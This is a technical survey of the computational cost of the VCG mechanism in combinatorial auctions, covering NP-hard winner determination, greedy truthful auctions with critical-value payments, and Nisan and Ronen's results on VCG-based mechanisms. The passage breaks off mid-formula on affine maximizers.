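# The computational cost of the VCG mechanism: combinatorial auctions and algorithmic mechanism design

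## The VCG mechanism and the problem of choosing winners, 1961 to 1998

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed between 1961 and 1973, is a general method for making a group decision when the participants' preferences are private. Each participant reports how much every possible outcome is worth to them, and an organizer picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Payments are set so that each participant does best by reporting honestly. The mechanism applies naturally to the combinatorial auction, an auction of several items at once in which bidders may bid on bundles. An airline, for example, may want a take-off slot at one airport only if it also gets a landing slot at another.

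In combinatorial auctions, VCG payments guarantee that truthful bidding is optimal only if the organizer finds the best outcome exactly. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for many others that most computer scientists believe have none. Algorithmic mechanism design, a field between economics and computer science that took shape around 1999, studies how much of the VCG guarantee can be kept when computing time is limited.

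### One item

Suppose a seller has one item and n bidders want it. Each bidder's value for the item is the most he or she would pay. This value is private, so neither the seller nor the other bidders know it. A bidder with value v who wins at price p has utility v − p, and a bidder who loses has utility 0. Here the seller wants to maximize welfare, which is the sum of the values that all participants place on the chosen outcome. With one item, this means giving it to the bidder who values it most. Welfare excludes payments because they only move money from bidders to the seller.

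Bidders may misreport their values. If winners pay their own bids, a bidder with value 10 who expects the others to stop at 7 will bid slightly more than 7, and if the guess is wrong, the item can go to someone who values it less. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Roughgarden's *Lectures on Combinatorial Auctions* (2008) motivates this rule with the ascending auction, where the price stops rising when the last rival drops out, at about the second-highest value.

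To see why honesty is optimal, let B be the highest rival bid. If the bidder values the item at less than B, an honest bid loses and yields 0, while a winning bid would mean paying B, more than the item is worth to the bidder. If the bidder values it at more than B, an honest bid wins at price B. Any other winning bid leads to the same price, and a losing bid forfeits the gain. The bid determines whether the bidder wins but doesn't affect the price. The mechanism is therefore truthful, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

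### The VCG rule and its proof

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended the idea to choices among any finite set of outcomes. The seller asks each bidder to report the value of every outcome, then chooses the outcome with the highest declared welfare. Each bidder pays the loss he or she causes the others, known as the Clarke payment, which is the welfare they would have had without the bidder minus the welfare they have with the bidder present. With a single item, the winner reduces the others' welfare by the second-highest bid and a loser does not reduce it at all, so the rule is the same as Vickrey's.

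The proof of truthfulness takes a few lines. Pick one bidder and hold the reports of all the others fixed. For an outcome x, write v(x) for the bidder's true value and D(x) for the total value that the others declare. Let H be the largest D(x) over all outcomes, that is, the welfare the others would have had without the bidder. If the seller chooses outcome x, the Clarke payment is H − D(x), and the bidder's utility is

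v(x) − [H − D(x)] = v(x) + D(x) − H.

The bidder cannot influence H, which depends only on what the others report, and therefore wants the seller to choose the outcome that maximizes v(x) + D(x). If the bidder reports v honestly, this sum is the declared welfare, which the seller already maximizes. No other report can lead to a better outcome for the bidder.

The argument relies on exact maximization at the step where the seller responds to an honest report. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that the utility formula holds for any algorithm the seller uses, optimal or not, provided that the payments follow the same pattern. But with a suboptimal algorithm, an honest report is not guaranteed to produce the largest value of v(x) + D(x). A false report might then lead the algorithm to a better outcome, and the bidder would profit from lying.

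Groves's version allows any quantity in place of H that the bidder's own report does not affect. Choosing H, as Clarke did, also ensures that payments are never negative, because H is the most that the others could have had. An honest bidder never does worse than by staying away, because the maximum of v(x) + D(x) is at least H when values are not negative. Both properties again require the seller to find true maxima.

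### An auction with two items

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham give a small example in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. A seller offers items a and b. Red bids 10 for a, Green bids 19 for a and b together, and Blue bids 8 for b. The seller can serve Green alone, for a declared welfare of 19, or Red and Blue together, for 18. VCG gives both items to Green. The others would have had 18 without Green and have 0 with Green, so Green pays 18. Red and Blue pay nothing. A greedy rule that took the bids with the highest price per item first would serve Red and Blue instead.

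Suppose all three bids are honest. If Red exaggerated and bid 12 instead, the total for Red and Blue would rise to 20, and Red would win item a. Red would then pay 19 − 8 = 11, one more than the item is worth to Red.

The guarantee covers only a bidder acting alone. If Red and Blue both raised their bids to 19, each would win and pay 19 − 19 = 0. Revenue can be low even without collusion. In *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions*, Kesselheim (2019) uses the same example with a value of 14 for Green. Red and Blue then win and pay 6 and 4 under VCG, so the seller collects 10 although Green offered 14. In *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions*, Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) consider low revenue and prices of this kind serious obstacles to using VCG in practice. These problems would remain even if the outcome were easy to compute. Several governments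 have sold radio spectrum under payment rules that avoid such prices but give up truthfulness.

### The computational burden

A seller can run VCG by hand for two items, but as the number of items grows, the first difficulty is that bidders have too many values to report. A full valuation assigns a number to each of the 2^m bundles that m items can form, which is more than a billion numbers per bidder for 30 items. Practical auctions let bidders submit a short list of bids instead. Whether bidders could convey enough about their values through a cleverer exchange of messages is a separate question about communication.

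Even when the bids are short, the seller must still solve winner determination, the problem of choosing the allocation with the highest total declared value. Each item can go to any of the n bidders or stay unsold, which makes (n + 1)^m allocations, or about 10^31 for 10 bidders and 30 items. Despite this number, the seller could find the best allocation by running m separate second-price auctions if every bidder valued a bundle at the sum of the values of its items. The difficulty comes from complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and from substitutes, which are worth less.

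To compute a bidder's Clarke payment, the seller must solve winner determination again without that bidder to find the best allocation for everyone else. Prasad and colleagues count n + 1 optimizations in general, one for the allocation and one for each of the n bidders. The seller can skip bidders who win nothing, because they pay nothing, but an auction with many winners still requires many additional optimizations.

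### Why winner determination is hard

A computation is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. For a combinatorial auction this means a power of n and m, provided that each bidder can describe his or her wishes briefly. The simplest such case is the single-minded bidder, who wants one particular bundle and assigns zero value to anything that lacks part of it. Such a bidder needs to report only the bundle and its value. The assumption is restrictive but has some basis in practice. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham cite a report by the economist Robert Wilson that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand were almost single-minded, each typically wanting all the locations in one area.

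Winner determination is NP-hard even when every bidder is single-minded. The proof uses the independent set problem, already known to be NP-hard, which is the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a network with no two joined by an edge. Any network can be turned into an auction in which each vertex is a bidder, each edge is an item, and each bidder offers 1 for the bundle of edges that touch their vertex. Two bidders can both win exactly when their bundles share no item, which means that no edge joins their vertices. The highest possible welfare therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, so a fast method for choosing winners would also find that set quickly.

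In a path of three vertices, 1–2–3, edge a joins 1 and 2, and edge b joins 2 and 3. Bidder 1 wants a, bidder 2 wants both a and b, and bidder 3 wants b. Each bidder values what they want at 1. The best allocation serves bidders 1 and 3, for a welfare of 2, and vertices 1 and 3 form the largest independent set. The auction with Red, Green and Blue has the same structure, but the values are 10, 19 and 8, so the middle bidder wins.

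This translation produces very simple auctions, in which every bid offers a price of 1, every bidder makes a single bid, and every item appears in exactly two bids. Limiting the size of bundles does not help much either. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm point out in *The Winner Determination Problem* that the problem stays NP-hard when every bundle contains exactly three items.

### How close a fast algorithm can come

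A seller short of time might accept less than the maximum welfare. An algorithm approximates welfare within a factor c if it always obtains at least 1/c of the maximum. The translation from networks to auctions preserves values, so any limit on approximating independent sets also applies to winner determination.

Johan Håstad proved in 1999 that, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the largest independent set in a network of n vertices within a factor n^(1−ε), unless NP = ZPP. He stated the result for cliques, which are sets of vertices all joined to one another, but swapping edges and non-edges turns cliques into independent sets. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, and ZPP is the class that randomized algorithms can solve without error in expected polynomial time. Few researchers expect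 the two classes to be equal. Choosing a single vertex achieves the factor n, so almost no useful guarantee is possible for independent sets.

For auctions, the natural way to state the bound is in terms of m, the number of items. A network with n vertices has fewer than n²/2 edges, so the matching auction has fewer than n²/2 items. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated welfare within a factor of m^(1/2−ε) would therefore approximate independent sets within n^(1−2ε), which Håstad's theorem rules out. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than √m. David Zuckerman later proved the underlying result for cliques without relying on randomness, so the bound now assumes only P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm.

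For single-minded bidders, fast algorithms can come within a factor of √m of the maximum welfare, which nearly matches the barrier. This is a weak guarantee, since with 100 items it guarantees only a tenth of the maximum. These limits are purely computational and would hold even if every bidder were honest.

### Easy cases and exact solvers

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance quickly. Some kinds of auction are still easy to solve, as are many instances of the hard kinds.

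If there are very few single-minded bidders, the seller can try every set of winners. With n bidders there are 2^n such sets, which is at most m when n is no larger than log₂ m. This works only if the bidders' wishes are simple. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm give an NP-hard case with only two bidders. The first bidder values item j at a_j, and the second values it at 2a_j but never values a bundle above 2t. Let A be the sum of all the a_j. Welfare can reach A + t only if some of the a_j sum to exactly t, and deciding whether such a subset exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

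When there are few items, the seller can find the best allocation by dynamic programming. Starting with single items and working up to larger sets, the seller records the highest value that bids can produce from each set. This value is the higher of the best bid for the whole set and the best total from splitting the set in two. The number of steps for m items grows as 3^m, because each item can be in the first part, in the second, or outside the set. This gives 59,049 steps for 10 items and about 3.5 billion for 20.

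A third approach is to restrict the bundles on which people may bid. Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad (1998), in *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions*, identified several restrictions that keep winner determination tractable. One allows bids only on single items and pairs, which makes the task a matching problem that fast algorithms can solve. Another arranges the items in a line and allows bids only on consecutive ones, so the seller can work along the line and record the best result so far. These restrictions suit some markets, such as those for adjacent frequency bands, but elsewhere they stop bidders from expressing what they want. Even with items in a line, the problem becomes NP-hard again if each bidder may name three alternative intervals and win at most one.

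The remaining option is to solve the general problem exactly and hope that the instance is manageable. The seller gives each bid a variable that equals 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses, and requires that no item be sold twice. A solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on welfare. It then branches on individual bids, setting each to win or lose, until it finds the best whole-number solution. By about 2002, *Linear Programming helps solving large multi-unit combinatorial auctions* had reported success with a few hundred items and a few thousand bids on ordinary computers. The number of items caused more difficulty than the number of bids.

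Commercial solvers now solve auctions of this size in seconds. In *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, Kang (2026) timed the Gurobi solver on auctions from the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite, a program that generates artificial bids resembling those in real markets. Gurobi reached the optimum in 0.1 seconds for 100 items and 500 bids, in 1.0 second for 256 items and 1,000 bids, and in 4.5 seconds for 512 items and 2,000 bids. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, its solutions were 14 to 20 percent below the optimum.

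Those times cover winner determination without payments, for one of the suite's seven types of auction. Prasad and colleagues timed the computation of VCG payments for all seven. With 64 or 128 items and 250 or 500 bids, the geometric mean was 2.7 seconds, but the slowest auction took 608.5 seconds, about ten minutes. When they included auctions with 1,000 bids, the slowest took 19,545 seconds, nearly five and a half hours. Auctions with real bids may take more or less time than these generated ones, but the gap between the typical and worst times matters to a seller with a deadline. Most solvers can stop early and return a good allocation, but the proof of truthfulness requires the exact maximum.

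## The first truthful mechanisms built to be computable, 1999 to 2002

*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), first presented at a conference in 1999, gave the field its name. Nisan and Ronen dropped the usual assumption that an algorithm's input is correct and treated the owners of the input as self-interested. They had the Internet in mind, where computers that share work or forward messages belong to different owners, who may misreport their costs if they benefit from it. Nisan and Ronen looked for mechanisms that are truthful and also run in polynomial time.

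VCG is sometimes both truthful and fast to compute. For example, in a network where each link has an owner with a private cost for carrying a message, a standard algorithm quickly finds the cheapest route from the costs the owners report. VCG pays the owner of each link on that route the cost of the cheapest route that avoids the link, minus the cost of the other links on the chosen route.

### Assigning tasks to machines

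Nisan and Ronen's main test case is harder. An organizer must assign tasks to n machines, and only the owner of a machine knows how long it needs for each task. The organizer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible, but VCG minimizes the total working time of all machines. It gives each task to the machine that is fastest at it and pays the owner according to the second-lowest reported time.

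Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, gives an example with n machines and n tasks, each of which takes one hour on machine 1 and slightly longer on any other. VCG assigns every task to machine 1, which finishes after n hours, although one task per machine would take little more than an hour. VCG never takes more than n times as long as the fastest schedule, because it minimizes total working time and finishes within that total, and no schedule can finish in less than 1/n of its own total working time.

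Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism, meaning one that uses no randomness, can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose that two machines need an hour for every task and that the mechanism gives four tasks to machine 2 and the rest to machine 1. Machine 1 then becomes almost instantaneous at its own tasks and very slightly slower at the others. The payment its owner can get for a given set of tasks depends only on the other owner's report, so the change makes the old set more attractive relative to every alternative. A truthful mechanism must therefore keep the same assignment. Machine 2 still works for four hours, but moving two of its tasks to machine 1 would cut this to about two.

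Nisan and Ronen conjectured that the true lower bound is n, which would mean that no deterministic truthful mechanism can improve on VCG. Over the next two decades, researchers raised the proven lower bound from 2 to 3 and then to roughly √n. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved the lower bound of n in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*.

Randomness improves the best possible guarantee by a factor of about two. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, November 2026) proved that no randomized truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2, even if honesty has to be optimal only on average over the mechanism's random choices. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proved the same bound and gave a mechanism that comes close to n/2 when n is large. Li, who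 credits ChatGPT with discovering the main proof, showed that a mechanism that is truthful on average can achieve exactly (n + 1)/2 for seven or more machines.

All these limits hold even with unlimited computing power. If the owners were honest, a polynomial-time algorithm would come within a factor of 2 of the best schedule, so the loss is due to the truthfulness requirement alone. In combinatorial auctions, by contrast, a seller with unlimited computing power could run VCG and lose no welfare. The difficulty there arises only when the mechanism must be both truthful and fast.

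### A greedy auction

Lehmann and colleagues addressed that difficulty in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, which also first appeared in 1999. They designed a fast auction for single-minded bidders and found payments that make it truthful. In *Truthful Approximation Mechanisms for Restricted Combinatorial Auctions*, Mu'alem and Nisan (2002) called this the key positive result known at the time.

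The seller scores a bid of v for a bundle of w items as v/w^α, where α ≥ 0 is a number the seller fixes in advance. The seller then goes through the bids from highest score to lowest, granting each bid whose bundle shares no item with a bundle already granted. Sorting n bids takes on the order of n log n steps, so the method is practical even for very large auctions.

The auction's worst-case performance depends on α. If α = 0, the highest amount comes first, and a bid slightly above 1 for all m items shuts out m bidders who each offer 1 for a single item. If α = 1, the highest amount per item comes first, and a bid slightly above 1 for one item shuts out a bid of m for everything. In both cases, the best allocation is worth almost m times as much as the one chosen. With α = 1/2, a bid for all m items comes first only if it is more than √m times the best bid for a single item, so in both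 situations the best allocation is worth at most √m times as much as the one chosen.

This bound holds for every auction with single-minded bidders. Lehmann and colleagues gave the original proof, and the following shorter version comes from lecture slides by Nisarg Shah. Take any allocation with the highest possible welfare and call its winning bids the optimal bids. An optimal bid j either wins in the greedy auction too or loses because an earlier winner i took one of its items. Match j with that winner i, or with itself if it wins. Since i has at least as high a score as j,

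v_j ≤ (v_i/√w_i) · √w_j.

Suppose that q optimal bids match the same winner i, and add up the inequality over all of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the q terms √w_j is at most √q times the square root of the sum of the w_j. The optimal bids win together, so their bundles do not overlap, and the sum of the w_j is at most m. Each of these bundles also contains a different item from i's bundle, so q is at most w_i. It follows that

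sum of the v_j ≤ (v_i/√w_i) · √w_i · √m = √m · v_i.

Every bid in the optimal allocation matches some winner in the greedy allocation. Summing over the greedy winners shows that the optimal welfare is at most √m times the greedy allocation's welfare.

This is close to the best guarantee possible in polynomial time, but the average result may be far better. Lehmann and colleagues cite experiments in which the greedy rule with α = 1/2 did extremely well, although the experiments used only one distribution of bids.

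### Why Clarke payments fail here

The greedy rule determines who wins, but the seller still has to set payments. Clarke payments do not work with this rule, as the earlier example shows. Red bids 10 for a, Green bids 19 for both items, and Blue bids 8 for b. If the seller ranks bids by amount per item, Red scores 10, Green 9.5 and Blue 8, so Red and Blue win.

To find Red's Clarke payment, the seller runs the greedy rule again without Red. Green now comes first and wins both items, so the others' welfare is 19. With Red present, it is 8, all of it Blue's. Red must therefore pay 19 − 8 = 11 for an item worth 10. Red would have done better to bid 9, lose to Green and pay nothing.

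If the seller maximized welfare exactly, 11 would be the right price, since Red could not win with a lower bid. Under the greedy rule, however, Red wins with any bid above 9.5. The Clarke formula still charges Red 11, the threshold under exact maximization.

### Charging the critical value

Lehmann and colleagues instead charge each winner the critical value, the lowest bid that would still win if the other bids stayed the same. Red pays 9.5, because Green would come first if Red bid any less. Blue pays nothing, because Red blocks Green whatever Blue bids, and nobody else wants b.

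The seller can read these prices off the sorted list by looking below each winner's bid for the first bid that lost only because of that winner. When bids are ranked by amount per item, the winner pays the losing bid's amount per item times the number of items won. If there is no such bid, the winner pays nothing. The number of steps needed to find all the payments grows at most with the square of the number of bids, whereas VCG requires solving a new NP-hard optimization problem for each winner.

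A different ranking can change both the winners and the prices. With α = 1/2, Green's score is 19/√2, or about 13.4, which beats Red's 10. Green wins both items and pays 10√2, or about 14.1, the bid at which Green's score would equal Red's. VCG also chooses Green, but charges 18.

A greedy auction can raise more or less money than VCG. Suppose one bidder offers 20 for two items together, and two others offer 9 and 1 for one item each. The first bidder wins in both auctions, paying 10 under VCG and 18 in the greedy auction with α = 1, where the price is twice the score of the bid of 9. In another of Lehmann and colleagues' examples, the two auctions again choose the same winners, but VCG raises 36 and the greedy auction raises 18.5.

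### Four conditions for truthfulness

The proof that the greedy auction is truthful rests on four conditions, which apply to any auction with single-minded bidders:

- Exactness: each bidder receives exactly the bundle named in the bid, or nothing.
- Monotonicity: a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more money or asks for only part of the same bundle.
- Critical payment: a winner pays the critical value.
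- Participation: a loser pays nothing.

Monotonicity ensures that each bundle has a critical value, below which all bids lose and above which all bids win. A bidder who wants bundle S, values it at v and names it honestly has only the amount left to choose. If the critical value is c, bidding v is optimal for the same reason as in a second-price auction, with c in place of the highest rival bid.

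The bidder could also name a different bundle T. If T lacks part of S, exactness means that winning T brings no value, and the price is never negative, so the bidder gains nothing. If T contains all of S and some extra items, the bidder still values it at v. By monotonicity, any amount that wins T would also win the smaller bundle S, so the critical value of S, and therefore its price, is no higher than that of T. Naming S at its true value is thus always at least as good as any lie.

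The greedy rule is monotone because offering more, or asking for fewer items, moves a bid up the list. Fewer winners then come before it, and a smaller bundle conflicts only with bids that the larger one also conflicted with.

Lehmann and colleagues showed that the four conditions are sufficient. Mu'alem and Nisan studied the case where the seller already knows which bundle each bidder wants and only the values are private. They proved that an auction in this setting that charges losers nothing is truthful if and only if its allocation rule is monotone and winners pay their critical values. The seller can find a critical value by rerunning the allocation algorithm with different bids to narrow down the threshold, so the payments are feasible to compute whenever the allocation is. A good monotone algorithm is therefore enough to build a truthful auction in this setting.

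Not every algorithm is monotone. Mu'alem and Nisan give the artificial example of a rule that picks the highest bidder if the sum of all bids is even and bidder 1 otherwise. Under this rule, a winner other than bidder 1 could lose by raising their bid by one.

A seller who runs two monotone algorithms and keeps the allocation with the higher welfare may end up with a rule that is not monotone. Suppose a bidder wins because the seller keeps the first algorithm's allocation, but would lose under the second. If the bidder offers more, the second algorithm may divide the items differently among the others and produce a higher welfare than the first, so the bidder now loses. Mu'alem and Nisan showed that the combination remains monotone if, for each algorithm, raising a bid never increases welfare while the bid is losing and never decreases it once the bid is winning. The greedy rules meet this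 condition, and so does an exhaustive search over all sets of at most k winners. With these methods, they obtained truthful auctions with a factor of ε√m for any fixed ε > 0, which matched the best polynomial-time algorithm then known even for honest bidders.

### Bidders with several bids

These results depend on each bidder wanting only one bundle. Lehmann and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. Red bids 12 for item a. Green values a at 10, b at 10 and the pair at 30, and submits a separate bid for each of the three. The mechanism ranks bids by amount per item. If Green bids honestly, the bid for the pair ranks first with a score of 15. Green wins both items and pays 24, which is Red's score of 12 for each item, leaving a utility of 6.

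If Green instead bids 23 for the pair, that bid's score falls to 11.5, below Red's 12. Red wins a, and Green's separate bid wins b at a price of 0, giving Green a utility of 10. The lie makes Green's bid for the pair lose, which lets its more profitable bid for b win. Under VCG, Green would have won the pair for 12, and an honest report would have been optimal.

A different payment rule would not help. Lehmann and colleagues prove this with two items, a and b, and two bidders, Red and Green, with bids again ranked by amount per item. Red honestly bids 10 for a. Green wants either b alone, worth x, or both items, worth y, where x is less than both 10 and y. If Green reports more than 20 for the pair, the greedy rule gives Green both items. If Green reports less than 20, Red wins a and Green gets only b.

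Suppose some payment rule made honesty optimal for Green. Green's price for the pair would have to be a fixed number P, because if it varied with Green's own report, Green would simply choose the cheapest report that wins the pair. The price of b alone would similarly be a fixed number Q. Two cases then lead to a contradiction:

- If y is just above 20 and x is just below 10, an honest Green receives the pair. For Green not to prefer b alone, P − Q can be at most 10.
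- If y is just below 20 and x is 0, an honest Green receives b alone. For Green not to prefer the pair, P − Q must be at least 20.

No prices satisfy both requirements. Green's preference between the pair and b depends on y − x, but under the greedy rule y alone determines which of them Green gets. Changing the power of bundle size in the score doesn't fix this. With α = 1/2, the threshold for the pair is about 14.1 instead of 20, and P − Q would have to be both at most 4.1 and at least 14.1.

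The result applies to greedy allocation and does not rule out other fast truthful mechanisms. Bidding honestly remains optimal for any single-minded bidder in the greedy auction, even if other bidders submit several bids. But bidders with more complicated preferences have to think strategically, and the √m guarantee assumes the bids reflect true values.

One response is to accept strategic bidding and ask how much welfare is lost. Lucier and Borodin (2009), in *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions*, studied greedy auctions at equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing strategy alone. They found that the worst-case loss of welfare is close to the greedy algorithm's approximation factor, whether winners pay their bids or their critical values. This guarantee requires bidders to reach an equilibrium, whereas bidders in a truthful auction don't need to predict what others will do.

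## Why VCG payments fail with approximate allocation, 2000 to 2007

Critical-value payments make the greedy auction truthful only for bidders who each want a single bundle. For bidders with more complex preferences, VCG was essentially the only general method, and it requires an exact optimum. An obvious compromise is to keep the VCG payment formula but compute the outcome with a faster, imperfect algorithm, which Nisan and Ronen call a VCG-based mechanism. In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, first presented at a conference in 2000 and published in full in 2007, they found that very few algorithms keep such a mechanism truthful.

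### What a bidder gains by lying

Whichever algorithm chooses the outcome x, a bidder's utility is still v(x) + D(x) − H, as in the original VCG proof. The first two terms are the welfare of x, measured with the bidder's true value and the others' reports. H is now usually the welfare that the algorithm obtains for the others when the bidder is absent. Since the bidder cannot affect H, the bidder gains by lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to an outcome with higher v(x) + D(x), and the gain equals the increase. For example, when Red underbid in the greedy auction with Clarke payments, welfare rose from 18 to 19 and Red's utility rose from −1 to 0.

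Nisan and Ronen illustrate the problem with a single item. Alice values it at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million, and the algorithm gives it to the second-highest bidder. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Without Alice, the algorithm would have chosen Carol, and the others' total value would have been $1 million. With Alice present, it is $1.7 million, so the formula pays her the difference of $0.7 million although she wins nothing. If she bids $1.5 million instead, she becomes the second-highest bidder, wins the item and pays $1 million, which leaves her a utility of $1 million. Lying therefore raises her utility by $0.3 million, the difference between her value and Bob's.

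Now Bob also has a reason to lie. Alice has reported only $1.5 million, which is less than the item is worth to him, so he gains $0.2 million by bidding $1.2 million and winning the item back. True welfare falls from $2 million to $1.7 million, because Bob's incentive depends on Alice's report, not her real value. If he bids less than $1 million, Carol wins.

Alice has no dominant strategy, because no single bid is best for her whatever the others do. Against bids of $1.7 million and $1 million, she does best with a bid between the two. If Bob bid $3 million, she would do best to bid more than that, so that Bob would win as the second-highest bidder. The outcome therefore depends on what the bidders believe about each other, how much risk they accept and how sophisticated they are.

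Good approximation algorithms have the same weakness as the impractical one that passes over the highest bidder. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design Through the lens of Multi-unit auctions* (Nisan 2014) considers two identical items and two bidders, each of whom values one item at 1.9 and both at 3.1. The algorithm rounds all values down to whole numbers and finds the best allocation for the rounded values, much as a standard near-optimal algorithm for identical items does. After rounding, one item is worth 1 and two are worth 3, so one bidder gets both items. Welfare is 3.1 instead of the possible 3.8, and the winner pays 3.1 and gains nothing. If this bidder instead claims a value of 3 for either one or two items, the algorithm gives each bidder one item. The bidder who lied then pays 3.1 − 1.9 = 1.2 and gains 0.7, which is again the whole improvement in welfare.

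### Optimizing over a smaller set

The seller can remove the reason to lie by limiting the possible outcomes in advance and optimizing exactly over those that remain. An algorithm's range is the set of outcomes it can produce across all possible reports. The algorithm is maximal in range if it always chooses the outcome in this set with the highest declared welfare.

A VCG-based mechanism with such an algorithm is truthful. If a bidder reports honestly, the algorithm chooses the outcome in its range with the largest v(x) + D(x), and no lie can produce an outcome outside the range. The argument is the original VCG proof applied to a smaller set of outcomes.

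For example, the seller can give all m items to the bidder who reports the highest value for the whole set. The range then has only n outcomes, and VCG payments make the sale a second-price auction for the whole set. If extra items never reduce a bundle's value, this auction achieves at least 1/min(n, m) of the optimal welfare. An optimal allocation has at most min(n, m) winners, so one of them contributes at least that fraction of its welfare, and that bidder values the whole set at least as much as their own bundle.

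### Why no other algorithm works

Nisan and Ronen proved that, apart from ties, a VCG-based mechanism for combinatorial auctions is truthful only if its algorithm is maximal in range. They assumed that bidders care only about the items they receive and that extra items never lower a bidder's value, but otherwise allowed any valuations. The argument below follows a shorter version of the proof in Dobzinski and Nisan's *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2006).

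Suppose a VCG-based mechanism is truthful but, for some true valuations v₁, …, vₙ, the algorithm does not choose the best outcome in its range, y. Since y is in the range, the algorithm chooses it for some other reports w₁, …, wₙ. Assume for now that no two outcomes have equal welfare.

For each bidder i, construct a third valuation zᵢ that assigns an enormous value to any bundle containing the bidder's share of y and almost none to other bundles. If the bidder gets nothing in y, let zᵢ be close to zero for every bundle. Changing a bidder's valuation from wᵢ to zᵢ then raises the value of y by at least as much as that of any other outcome, or lowers it by no more. The same is true of a change from vᵢ to zᵢ. The proof changes the reports one bidder at a time:

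1. Start with the reports w, for which the algorithm chooses y, and change bidder 1's report to z₁. Suppose the outcome changed to some x. If w₁ were the true valuation, truthfulness would require w₁(y) + D(y) > w₁(x) + D(x), since otherwise reporting z₁ would pay. If z₁ were the true valuation, it would require z₁(x) + D(x) > z₁(y) + D(y). Adding the two gives z₁(x) − w₁(x) > z₁(y) − w₁(y), which contradicts the way z₁ was constructed. The outcome therefore stays y.
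2. Do the same for the other bidders in turn. The algorithm still chooses y when everyone reports z.
3. Now change the reports from zᵢ to vᵢ, again one bidder at a time. At every stage y is the best outcome in the range, because it is best under v and the bidders still reporting zᵢ favor it even more. If a change moved the outcome away from y, a bidder with true valuation vᵢ could bring y back by reporting zᵢ, and would profit. Truthfulness rules this out, so the outcome stays y.
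4. After the last change everyone reports v, and the algorithm chooses y. But by assumption it chose something else.

Truthfulness directly restricts only what one bidder can achieve alone. Under v, an algorithm might fail to choose y unless several bidders changed their reports together. No single bidder could then profit from lying when the true valuations are v, even though the outcome is not the best in the range. The proof shows that some bidder could profit under other valuations. It uses the exaggerated valuations z to get from w to v by changing one bidder's valuation at a time, and truthfulness applies to each change.

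Valuations that produce ties are a negligible fraction of all valuations (they have measure zero), and the proof avoids them by adjusting z slightly. At a tie, the algorithm may choose an outcome that it never chooses elsewhere. That outcome's welfare must still equal the maximum over the usual range, because a jump in welfare would give a bidder a reason to report a slightly different valuation. This last argument requires values that can vary continuously. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the conclusion holds when values come in fixed steps, such as whole dollars.

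### Withheld items and unlimited costs

If a truthful VCG-based mechanism is suboptimal, its range must lack at least one division of the items. Suppose that each bidder wants exactly the bundle that the missing division would assign to them. No two bidders want the same item, so the seller could satisfy everyone. But the algorithm cannot choose that division, so at least one item fails to reach the only bidder who wants it.

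Nisan and Ronen call an auction "reasonable" if an item that only one bidder wants always goes to that bidder. No suboptimal truthful VCG-based mechanism is reasonable. Unless P = NP, that includes every truthful VCG-based mechanism that runs in polynomial time. For example, suppose Red bids 10 for item a, Blue bids 8 for item b, and no one else bids. A seller who must give everything to one bidder gives both items to Red, although only Blue wants b.

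Nisan and Ronen expected most natural algorithms, including greedy rules and local search, to avoid this mistake. Unless such an algorithm is optimal, it cannot be maximal in range, so combining it with VCG payments gives some bidders a reason to lie. Unreasonable auctions can still be useful. Qiu and Weinberg report in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-Based Mechanisms for All Approximation Guarantees* that maximal-in-range mechanisms have the best known guarantees of any deterministic truthful mechanisms with feasible communication, in every setting studied before their work.

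The consequences are more severe when the aim is to minimize costs. In one of Nisan and Ronen's examples, an organizer wants to send a film from one computer to many others over a network, using the cheapest tree of links that reaches every recipient. Only the owner of each link knows its cost. A truthful VCG-based mechanism for this problem either always finds the cheapest tree or sometimes chooses one that is arbitrarily more expensive, in which case Nisan and Ronen call its algorithm "degenerate".

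The proof starts with costs for which the algorithm misses the cheapest tree, then raises the costs of all links outside that tree, one owner at a time. If the algorithm switched to the cheapest tree after one of these increases, that owner could have reported the higher costs from the start and profited from the better outcome, so truthfulness rules out the switch. The algorithm must therefore keep choosing other trees, all of which use links whose costs can rise without limit, while the cost of the cheapest tree stays the same.

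The proof assumes that costs have no upper bound and that the film could still reach everyone if any one owner's links were removed. It concerns the worst case, and a degenerate algorithm may still do well on typical networks. But this problem has no counterpart to auctioning the whole set of items together, which always secures a fixed fraction of the maximum welfare.

### Weights and other payments

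The seller can also give some participants or outcomes more weight. An affine maximizer chooses the outcome x with the largest value of

a₀(x) + a₁w₁(x) + … + aₙwₙ(x),

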